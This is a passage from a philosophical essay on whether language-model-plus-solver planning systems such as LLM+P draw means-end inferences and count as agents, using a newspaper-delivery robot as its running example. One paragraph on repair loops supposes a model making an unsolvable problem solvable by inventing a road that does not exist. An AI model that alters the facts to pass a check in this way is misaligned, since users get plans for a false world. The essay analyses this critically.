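It is also difficult to treat the model and the solver as one reasoner when both produce a plan. Some models work out a plan in the reasoning trace before the solver starts, and the solver often returns a different one. Both plans may be valid, but a person considering two routes has to choose one before setting off. A fixed pipeline doesn't compare the plans. The code forwards the solver's plan and drops the model's. This looks more like two planners with a rule for which plan to use than one planner who has made a decision.

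The other difference, the agency problem, concerns who consults the outside resource. Otto opens the notebook himself because he wants to go to the museum. In Digital Andy, the app looks up the information and passes the result to the model. Every exchange begins and ends with the app, so it isn't clear why the database should be an extension of the model rather than the model an extension of the app. Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy isn't an extended system, although they note that this is the lead author's view and that not all three agree on how important the problem is.

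LLM+P also uses a program that calls the model, then the solver, then perhaps the model again. If any part of this system has an extended mind, the best candidate is that program, but it is hard to take seriously the idea that a short script has one.

That counts against the view that the model is the reasoner and the solver an extension of it, but not against the view that only the whole system reasons and no part is central. Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, recommends a similar shift, from asking what belongs to a mind to asking what belongs to the system that produces a certain behaviour. The aim is to give credit accurately. If a model gets its sums right only with a calculator, the credit for reliability belongs to the pair. This is a good way to find out what a system can do, but it leaves open who draws the inferences. One of Trott's examples is a crew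 who navigate a ship together. They can fix the ship's position together even though each member draws only some of the inferences.

### Three ways to connect them

The agency problem doesn't affect all designs equally, because they differ in what starts the solver and in how much the model learns from it:

| Design | What starts the solver | What comes back to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline, such as LLM+P | Code | At most the finished plan, to put into English |
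| Repair loop | Code | Errors in the file, or a report that the solver found no plan |
| Solver as a tool, such as MCP-Solver or PDDLCoder | The model | Errors, reports and results |

In a repair loop, code checks the model's file, runs the solver and returns any errors for the model to correct. The model and the solver then affect each other, as the parts of a coupled system should. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a file that follows the rules of PDDL but leaves out a connection between two places. Without the connection, a truck can't move, so the solver finds no plan. The feedback leads the model to add the connection.

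The models had up to five rounds of repair on each of 1,000 problems from 13 domains, and training helped more than repair for the models that benefited from training. Training Llama 3.1-8B raised the share of readable files that the planner could solve from 9.7% to 80.1%, and repair added only 0.6 percentage points. Repair added 1.7 and 3.7 points for two other models. Its largest gain, 7.9 points, was for GPT-OSS-20B, where it little more than offset the loss that training had caused. The solver's feedback therefore had little effect on most of the final files.

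In a repair loop, the model may also make a problem solvable by changing the facts. If there is no road between the two places and the model adds one, the resulting plan will be for a map that is wrong. A person who did this would be engaging in wishful thinking, because they would have adopted a belief to make their end look attainable. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues' results don't suggest that this happened often, since agreement with the plans for the correct files rose along with the number of solvable problems.

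*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* reports more mixed results. GPT-4.1-mini had up to three attempts at each file, which had to pass several automatic checks and satisfy the same model acting as a critic. On one set of problems, repair raised the share of accepted files from 33% to 50%, and the share equivalent to a correct reference file from 18% to 27%. In three other domains, acceptance hardly changed, while the share that matched the reference fell from 67% to 57%. A file that differs from the reference can still be right, but here repair replaced files that the model had got right the first time. The critic may have contributed. The researchers checked 24 of its verdicts by hand, agreed with 13, and found that it had rejected eight files that were faithful to the request.

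Even a successful repair isn't much like choosing means. The messages are about whether the file states the problem properly, and they don't lead the model to compare picking up both papers at once with making two trips. Code also starts every round, so the agency problem remains.

### Calling the solver as a means

Smart and colleagues think "active" retrieval could get around the agency problem. In active retrieval, a model either answers from memory or looks something up, depending on how good its own answer is likely to be. A model that can call a solver has a similar choice, and there is a good case that making that choice is a means-end inference. The end is a valid plan for the two deliveries, the instrumental belief is that running Fast Downward on a correct file will produce one, and the action is the tool call.

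If this is right, whether the model calls the planner should depend on both premises. A model asked to write a poem about newspapers should not call the planner. If the model is told that the planner is broken, or that the planner runs out of time on more than 50 blocks, it should plan large problems without the planner or report that it can't. A model whose calls vary in these ways meets the minimal requirement for means-end inference.

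A tool call can also come about without a means-end inference. If the prompt contains an instruction to run the planner on every planning problem, the designer has chosen the means, and the model only has to recognise a planning problem. In active retrieval, the judgement relies on the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its first answer. A fixed rule to look things up whenever those probabilities fall below a certain level would trigger a lookup whether or not the database contained anything that could help. The call is an inference only if its expected result affects whether the model makes it.

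To choose well between planning alone and using a solver, a model would need accurate beliefs about its own abilities as well as the solver's. Scores for planning without a solver suggest that models differ in what they can plan. DeepSeek-R1 could safely plan flights by itself and leave the packages to a solver, but that policy would suit GPT-5.2 badly, because it fails more than a third of the flight problems. GPT-5.2 also almost always fails on the disguised blocks, where GLM-5 does well.

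These scores indicate when a call would help, but there is less evidence about whether models make calls at the right times. In MCP-Solver and PDDLCoder, models called solvers repeatedly and used the results to correct their input, but a solver was the obvious tool in both systems. A model's stated reasons for calling a tool don't settle this either, since the models that Esakkiraja and colleagues tested often justified decisions that the researchers had reversed.

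Suppose that a model does infer that it should call the solver. The means it has chosen is to do whatever the solver returns. A driver who decides to follow the satnav has a way to get to the hospital before knowing any of the turns. But that decision would be the same in any town, and it includes no reason to turn left at the church. Similarly, the model's inference that it should call the solver doesn't include the inference that both pick-ups should come first.

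When the solver returns the plan, the model can believe that these six actions will get the papers to A and B, because a reliable planner returned them for a file that states the problem correctly. From the end and this belief, the model can draw a further inference to carrying out the six actions. This is a complete means-end inference, even though the model didn't search for the plan. The solver finds the plan without adopting it, and the model can then adopt it because it works.

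In LLM+P, no part of the system does this. The model translates the plan into English, or the code sends it to the robot, and neither step depends on whether the plan serves the user's end.

### The manager and the engineer

Relying on a solver in this way is like ordinary delegation. A manager needs a footbridge that will hold 200 people, and asks an engineer which beams to buy. The engineer does the calculations and the manager orders the beams. The manager has reasoned from an end to a means, using the engineer's advice as a premise, but hasn't drawn the engineer's inference and might not be able to follow it. We don't need a third thinker made up of the two to explain why the beams are right.

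Philosophers of mathematics have debated a similar reliance since Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math* recounts that the proof reduced infinitely many maps to a finite number of cases, and that their program took more than 1,000 hours of computer time to check them all. No person could have checked them by hand. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians therefore know the theorem partly by experiment, and that mathematical knowledge doesn't always come from reasoning alone.

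Tyler Burge disagreed. *Cognition through Understanding*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece on his essays, explains that he distinguishes justification, for which a person can cite reasons, from entitlement, which a person can have without being able to cite any. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey side with Burge about the four-color theorem, holding that Appel and Haken could know it by reason alone because their program simply automated forms of reasoning that human mathematicians use.

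This dispute is about what kind of knowledge people get from the program. Both sides assume that a mathematician who reads the result hasn't gone through the cases. If Burge is right, someone can know a conclusion as well as if they had reasoned their way to it, even though a machine carried out the steps. So even if a model ends up with a good plan and is entitled to rely on it, that doesn't show that the model drew the inference that produced the plan.

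A defender of the composite system could reply that Appel and Haken, not their computer, get the credit for proving the four-color theorem, so perhaps a model can also get credit for an inference whose steps a solver carried out. But Appel and Haken had worked out why checking those cases would prove the theorem. In planning, the people closest to that position are the solver's programmers and the expert who wrote the domain file. A model that sends a solver a goal and gets back a plan is more like a mathematician who uses the theorem in later work. PDDLCoder's model is somewhere in between, because it wrote the premises the solver works from.

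Duede and Davey think that language models, unlike Appel and Haken's program, have opaque workings, but that an attached proof-checker can make up for this. The model is likewise the weak point of a composite planning system. A classical planner follows rules that a person could follow with enough time, and a separate program can check its plan one action at a time. Checking whether `(satisfied a)` is what the user wanted is much harder. For example, only 13 of the critic's 24 verdicts were sound. If the model describes the problem wrongly, the solver's plan will be correct for a different problem from the user's.

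Extension and delegation seem to call for different kinds of trust. Otto accepts what is written in his notebook without question, and on Clark's view, as Adams and Aizawa report it, people shouldn't usually need to examine such information as they would another person's opinion. A manager who delegates a calculation to an engineer can question the figures. In a fixed pipeline, the model doesn't start the process, and it accepts the result automatically only because it has no chance to reject it. A model with tools does start the process, but it can also check the result, as Szeider's models did when they detected wrong solutions.

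In practice, though, these models looked for errors in their own input, not in the solver. When a plan in PDDLCoder moves a ring from under another, the model repairs its domain file without checking whether the planner searched properly, just as someone using a calculator suspects a mistyped number before a faulty chip. A model that always had a planner available, chose to call it, and relied on its search without checking it would come close to meeting Clark and Chalmers's conditions.

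Clark and Chalmers might see delegation as compatible with shared thinking. They allow that an accountant or a collaborator could hold some of a person's beliefs, if the person trusts and relies on them enough and can easily consult them. But people can believe what their accountant has worked out without having worked it out themselves. So even on this view, the case that the model and the solver share the plan is stronger than the case that they share the inference behind it.

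Delegation explains the behaviour of a model with tools without treating the model and its tools together as a third thinker, and it distinguishes finding a plan from adopting one. It fits LLM+P only if the user is the one delegating to the solver. The user wants the papers delivered, chooses to run the system and decides whether to let the robot carry out the plan. The model translates between the user and the solver, which have no language in common.

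## What follows for calling the model or the system an agent?

A person who asks LLM+P to deliver two newspapers is an agent by any standard. Whether anything inside the system is also an agent does not seem to depend on which part draws the means-end inference. It would if drawing such an inference made something an agent, or if an agent always had to draw its own. But the solver casts doubt on the first claim, and an ordinary car journey casts doubt on the second.

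### Inferring without acting

Even if the solver does infer which actions would get papers to A and B, few people would call it an agent, because it prints six lines and stops. In Bratman, Israel and Pollack's design, too, the means-end reasoner finds ways to carry out intentions that belong to the agent as a whole.

One reply is that the solver performs no real inference because its steps aren't thoughts. But it is unclear why a system whose steps were thoughts would be an agent if it never acted on its conclusions. A defender could instead say that working out the means counts as a means-end inference only if the reasoner has adopted the end. The engineer who merely calculates how to flood the valley hasn't adopted that end, so the calculation wouldn't count. This saves the claim but makes it uninformative. If a reasoner must already have an end it is ready to act on to draw a means-end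 inference, then having that end and being ready to act on it make the reasoner an agent, and the inference is only a sign of both.

### Acting without working out the means

A driver who follows a satnav to the hospital turns left at the church in order to get there, and can say so if a passenger asks. The driver acts for an end but has not inferred that turning left is a means to it.

The driver did at least infer that following the satnav was a means, so perhaps an agent must infer something, even if it leaves the details to others. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial, error and reward, casts doubt on this too. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains one method, Q-learning. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of the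 error

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action there according to the current estimates, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose we train the newspaper robot this way, with one paper and one customer. It gets a reward of 1 for a delivery and nothing for anything else. γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and each update corrects the error in full. The first time the robot happens to pick up the paper, go to the customer and deliver it, only the estimate for delivering changes, from 0 to 1. The second time, the estimate for moving to the customer with the paper rises to 0.9. The third time, the estimate for picking up the paper rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The robot now has a reason to start by picking up the paper, at least in the sense that this action has a high estimate, although picking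 up the paper has never earned a reward.

The robot picks up the paper because this leads to a delivery, but it never combines a goal with a claim about what picking up the paper achieves. Butlin counts such systems as agents, since they produce outputs because of what those outputs make possible later. Someone who finds this too broad may be thinking of human intentional action. Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it difficult to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency.

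### Does an agent have to learn?

Butlin defines an agent as a system that produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning. That process must also be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and that its function is to get good results over a whole series of interactions. By this definition, AlexNet, a network that learned to label photographs, isn't an agent. Its labels had no effect on which photograph came next, so it couldn't learn to use one output to prepare for another.

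The solver chooses actions for what they lead to, but it hasn't learned to do so. People supply its description of the world, and according to Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, this leaves planners with too little autonomy to be agents. Butlin contrasts them with R-Max, a program that learns by exploration what each action leads to and how much reward each state brings, then looks several steps ahead and takes the first action of the best sequence. Butlin argues that reinforcement learners that search ahead like this can even act for reasons. If a robot learned by trial and error what picking up, moving and delivering do, wrote the results into a domain file and ran Fast Downward on it, the robot would apparently qualify as an agent, even though it would use the same search as today's solver, which doesn't qualify.

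This account relies heavily on history. Nobody had worked out the home robot's detour with the mustard bottle in advance, so the designers' knowledge doesn't fully explain it. Butlin considers basing agency on reasoning in the moment instead, but objects that this wouldn't distinguish AlexNet from a Q-learning program that plays video games, since neither reasons much before each output. That objection shows only that reasoning in the moment isn't necessary for agency; it could still be sufficient. A better reason to deny that the solver is an agent is that it never acts on what it finds.

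A language model that has only learned to predict the next word resembles AlexNet, because its guesses during training don't affect the text that follows. Many developers then use reinforcement learning to improve the model's answers, which makes it harder to say whether the model is an agent. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides from Sorbonne Université, summarises a later paper by Butlin that ranks several kinds of system. In his ranking, chatbots trained on human ratings qualify as agents with reservations, since their training rewards single replies and not whole conversations. Programs that evaluate their own failures and use what they find in the next attempt clearly qualify.

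If the model in LLM+P is an agent in this sense, its action may be writing a problem file rather than delivering newspapers. Its training rewarded good replies, so its end would be a file that does what the prompt requires. PDDLCoder's model is more like the self-evaluating programs, because each failed plan affects what it writes next, but the result it works towards is still a correct pair of files.

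### Goals that aren't desires

Butlin also distinguishes having a goal from having a desire. The slides illustrate this with the philosopher Quinn's example of Radioman, who is in a state that makes him turn on radios but sees nothing good about doing so. Butlin concludes that a desire must figure in practical reasoning, not just cause behaviour that achieves a goal. In practical reasoning, the process that selects actions succeeds or fails according to how well those actions serve the objective. The system must also acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together, as when frustration leads a person to give one up.

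The practical-reasoning condition fits the solver surprisingly well, because a planner whose actions didn't reach the goal would have failed at its job. A language model's original job was to predict text, and it is an open question whether training has also given it the job of choosing actions that serve a goal.

But the solver can't meet the condition on how desires fit together. If a goal requires a paper both to be and not to be on A's doorstep, the solver can only report that no plan exists. A person with these two wishes might drop the one that mattered less.

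### Five dimensions

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes replacing the single question of whether something is an agent with a profile along five dimensions. Applied to LLM+P connected to a robot, Dung's criteria give roughly this result:

| Dimension | What it involves | Model | Solver | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in many situations, despite disturbances | Aims at accurate text | Searches for any goal it receives, then stops | Stops trying if the plan fails |
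| Autonomy | Starting by itself; relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | Has learned a lot, but waits for a prompt | Waits for a file and doesn't learn | Waits for a request |
| Efficacy | Changing the world without help | Produces only text | Produces only text | Moves newspapers |
| Planning | Planning ahead, with a learned sensitivity to instrumental value | Depends on its training | None, since people programmed it | At most what the model has learned |
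| Intentionality | Having beliefs and reflecting on one's reasons | Disputed | None | At most what the model has |

The planner scores nothing for planning, because Dung follows Butlin in counting only a learned sensitivity to instrumental value. But it has a feature that Dung associates with high levels of goal-directedness. In goal-directed control, a system represents the value of outcomes separately from which actions produce them, and combines the two when it chooses. A planner's input has this form, with the goal in one file and the actions in another.

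It is less clear whether the solver meets even the minimal standard for goal-directedness. Dung denies that a pocket calculator has goals, because it doesn't keep seeking any state, but allows that a chess program has some, because we can predict its moves by supposing it is trying to capture the queen. A planner that runs once per request falls somewhere between the two. If it is more like the calculator, then on Dung's account it isn't an agent at all, because the other four dimensions presuppose some goal-directedness.

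Adding up the parts' scores for agency doesn't give the score for the whole system. The robot gives the system efficacy that neither the model nor the solver has alone. But even if the model can reflect on its reasons, that reflection can't change the robot's route in LLM+P, because the model finishes its part before the solver chooses the route.

### Adapting to a different world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a causal definition of agents, roughly as systems that would adapt their policy, or way of choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The solver's plan changes only when its input file does. It returned a different plan when an expert edited the file to limit the robot to one paper at a time, which seems to meet the definition. But if the robot's gripper breaks so that it can hold only one paper, the plan stays the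 same until somebody edits the file.

The solver together with an expert who watches the robot and corrects the file would adapt. So whether we call the system an agent depends on where we draw its boundary. Abel and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this holds for agency in general, because any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame. Some boundaries are still more useful than others. We can explain today's six actions without mentioning the expert, but we need the expert to explain why the plan changed the week after the gripper broke.

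Replanning moves some of the expert's work into the system. Suppose the robot has both papers and drops paper 1 down a drain on the way to A, but there is a spare, paper 3, at the home base. In a fixed pipeline, the plan fails when the robot tries to deliver paper 1. A few lines of extra code could compare the robot's actual situation with the expected one, write a new starting state and run the solver again with the same goal. The shortest plan is now:

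1. (deliver paper2 a)
2. (move a home)
3. (pick-up paper3 home)
4. (move home b)
5. (deliver paper3 b)

The system now keeps pursuing the goal after a disturbance, as Dung's minimal goal-directedness requires, and the extra code keeps the goal stored after the solver has stopped. But if the robot dropped the paper because it can no longer hold two, the system will send it out with two again tomorrow, because it has updated its information about where things are but not about what actions achieve. To adapt in Kenton and colleagues' sense, the system would also have to revise the domain file. If it did so by learning from its failures, it would also come much closer to Butlin's definition.

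### Do language models have beliefs, desires and intentions?

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, split the question into whether models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet all the conditions for representation set by several philosophical theories. These theories variously require internal states that carry information about the world, cause behaviour, combine as they do in ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about action. Models' play in games suggests that they make plans, but the evidence doesn't settle whether their outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals.

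Researchers can look for intentions without settling every question about minds. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention causally and use the definition to infer the intentions of reinforcement learners and language models from their behavior. In a planning system, we would want to know whether the model's choice of goal depends on what the delivery would achieve.

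Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many leading theories imply that language agents, which are models with added software that stores memories and goals and puts them back into the prompt, can have beliefs and desires. One is Jerry Fodor's theory that thinking takes place in an inner "language of thought", which for these systems would be English. But a planner also has a sentence-like goal and sentence-like claims about what actions do, written in PDDL, and together they cause it to return a suitable plan. If stored sentences with the right effects were enough, PDDL would be a planner's language of thought. Someone who finds that absurd needs to add that the system must respond to what the sentences mean, which a language model may do and a planner doesn't.

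The theory must also exclude puppets, whose movements might look like a thinker's. According to Sorbonne Université, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that a system has no mental states if someone else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. When GPT-OSS worked out an itinerary in its trace and wrote a program that only printed it, the program was a puppet of the model in this sense, if the model has beliefs and desires. LLM+P isn't a puppet of its model, because the model needn't have any view about the route. But this removes only one obstacle to saying that the whole system has a mind.

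*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) also considers systems that include more than the model, and reports that adding functions such as memory, planning and action selection can produce more robust agency in a wider range of tasks. LLM+P adds planning but keeps no memory of earlier deliveries.

### The case against

Keshet argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) that language models lack the kind of agency that moral responsibility requires. An agent of that kind commits itself to an action and regards the action as its own, so its states must be meaningful to it and not just to people who interpret them. Keshet holds that a model's states have only derived intentionality, as a thermometer's reading does. A model also usually selects each token at random from a set of likely ones, which Keshet does not count as choosing.

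In LLM+P, Liu and colleagues removed the randomness by always taking the model's most probable answer, which surely made the model neither more nor less of an agent. The argument therefore depends little on randomness and rests on the claim about meaning. Keshet supports that claim partly by describing how models learn to predict text written by people, without using their own outputs. But reinforcement learning does use a model's own outputs. Millière and Buckner also warn against the "redescription fallacy", the assumption that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else. Training on a task can produce abilities that a description of the task doesn't mention.

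In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) draw on embodied theories of mind, which connect thinking with a living body's activity. They define an autonomous agent as something that is a product of its own activity, generates its own norms or goals, and is a lasting source of its interaction with its surroundings. They argue that a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" that can take part in purposefully structured tasks without having a purpose of its own.

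That is a fair description of a model that turns requests into PDDL. But the condition that an agent must be a product of its own activity would exclude a planning system no matter how well it reasoned. If Barandiaran and Almendros are right, knowing which part draws the means-end inference could never show that the system is an autonomous agent.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, don't require an agent to be alive or conscious. For them, an agent is a system that things can be "up to", and what it does depends partly on what it has learned as an individual. It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but it isn't up to a Mars rover whether to explore. They conclude that current language models aren't agents yet, though adding memory and specialised tools might help to produce one. LLM+P starts every delivery with the same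 model, domain file and example, so nothing that happened on Monday affects what it does on Tuesday.

### Whose end is it?

When the newspaper robot sets out, the end of getting A and B their papers may be in several places. The user wants it, the prompt contains it in English, the model may represent it while processing the prompt, and the goal line contains it in PDDL until the solver stops.

What makes each of these disappear matters more than how long it lasts. The user's end lapses when the papers arrive or the user changes their mind. The goal line has no effect after the solver finishes, even if the robot then drops both papers. In *Position*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) warn more generally against assuming that agents built on language models can sustain coherent goals. In the simple Delivery case, the end belongs to the user, and the prompt and the file only record it.

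Requests that leave more open are different. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that users can find it difficult or impossible to specify an agent's plans and sub-goals in advance, and that AI agency lets them supply just the end goal. For example, customer A might ask for last night's football results without asking for a newspaper. If the model decides that delivering one would serve the request, that delivery is a subordinate end that began with the model.

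Suppose A hears the results on the radio before the robot leaves. Someone delivering the paper only to inform A would now see no reason to go. A fixed pipeline would send the robot anyway, because the goal line doesn't include the reason for the delivery. If a model with access to the news cancelled the trip, but wouldn't have cancelled it if A also wanted the crossword, we would have good grounds to attribute the subordinate end to the model.

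### The wrong goal and a perfect search

Suppose the user types, "A is away this week, so just take a paper to B." The model writes a goal in which both A and B get a paper. The solver finds the shortest plan for that goal, and the robot leaves a paper on A's doorstep each day. By Friday, a burglar has noticed the five papers there.

The solver hasn't made a mistake. Someone who mishears the name of a town and works out the fastest train to the wrong one has still reasoned correctly about trains. The model may have misunderstood the request, or it may have understood it and written the wrong line. Asking it which customers should get a paper would help to show which happened, since a model that answers "only B" has probably made a slip in writing the file.

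Keshet would say that neither is a mistake. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is malfunctioning, but it isn't mistaken, because the reading means nothing to it. On Goldstein and Levinstein's view, a model's internal state can be true or false, so a model that wrongly represents A as wanting a paper is mistaken. The two sides disagree about whether the model has thoughts, but they can agree about which line of the file needs correcting.

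Whether the inference is good depends on which system we take to be drawing it. If the solver draws it, the inference starts from the goal in the file and has no errors. If the composite system draws it, the inference starts from the user's request, and three of the six actions do nothing to achieve what the user asked for. In that case, the composite system has chosen its means badly, even though every step of the search was correct.

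Who delivered the paper to A depends on whether the model or the system is an agent. The user set the robot going but didn't intend that delivery. If the model is an agent that misunderstood the request and adopted the end it thought the user had, it may have intended the delivery. If nothing in the system is an agent, the delivery was an unintended result of what the user did, like a wrong word that autocorrect puts into a message.

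Neither answer determines who, besides the burglar, is to blame for the burglary. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, says that an agent is morally responsible for an action if it is appropriate to praise, blame or punish the agent for it. Punishing the solver would be pointless, and Keshet assigns responsibility to designers, deployers, users and institutions. Their shares depend on facts such as whether the user saw the plan, whose fourth line is `(deliver paper1 a)`. A user who approved the plan without reading it bears some of the blame. If the company's robot sets off without showing anyone the plan, the company bears more, especially if it knew how often its model got goals wrong. Parents often have to answer for what a toddler did on purpose, so proof that the model was an agent wouldn't necessarily excuse the company.
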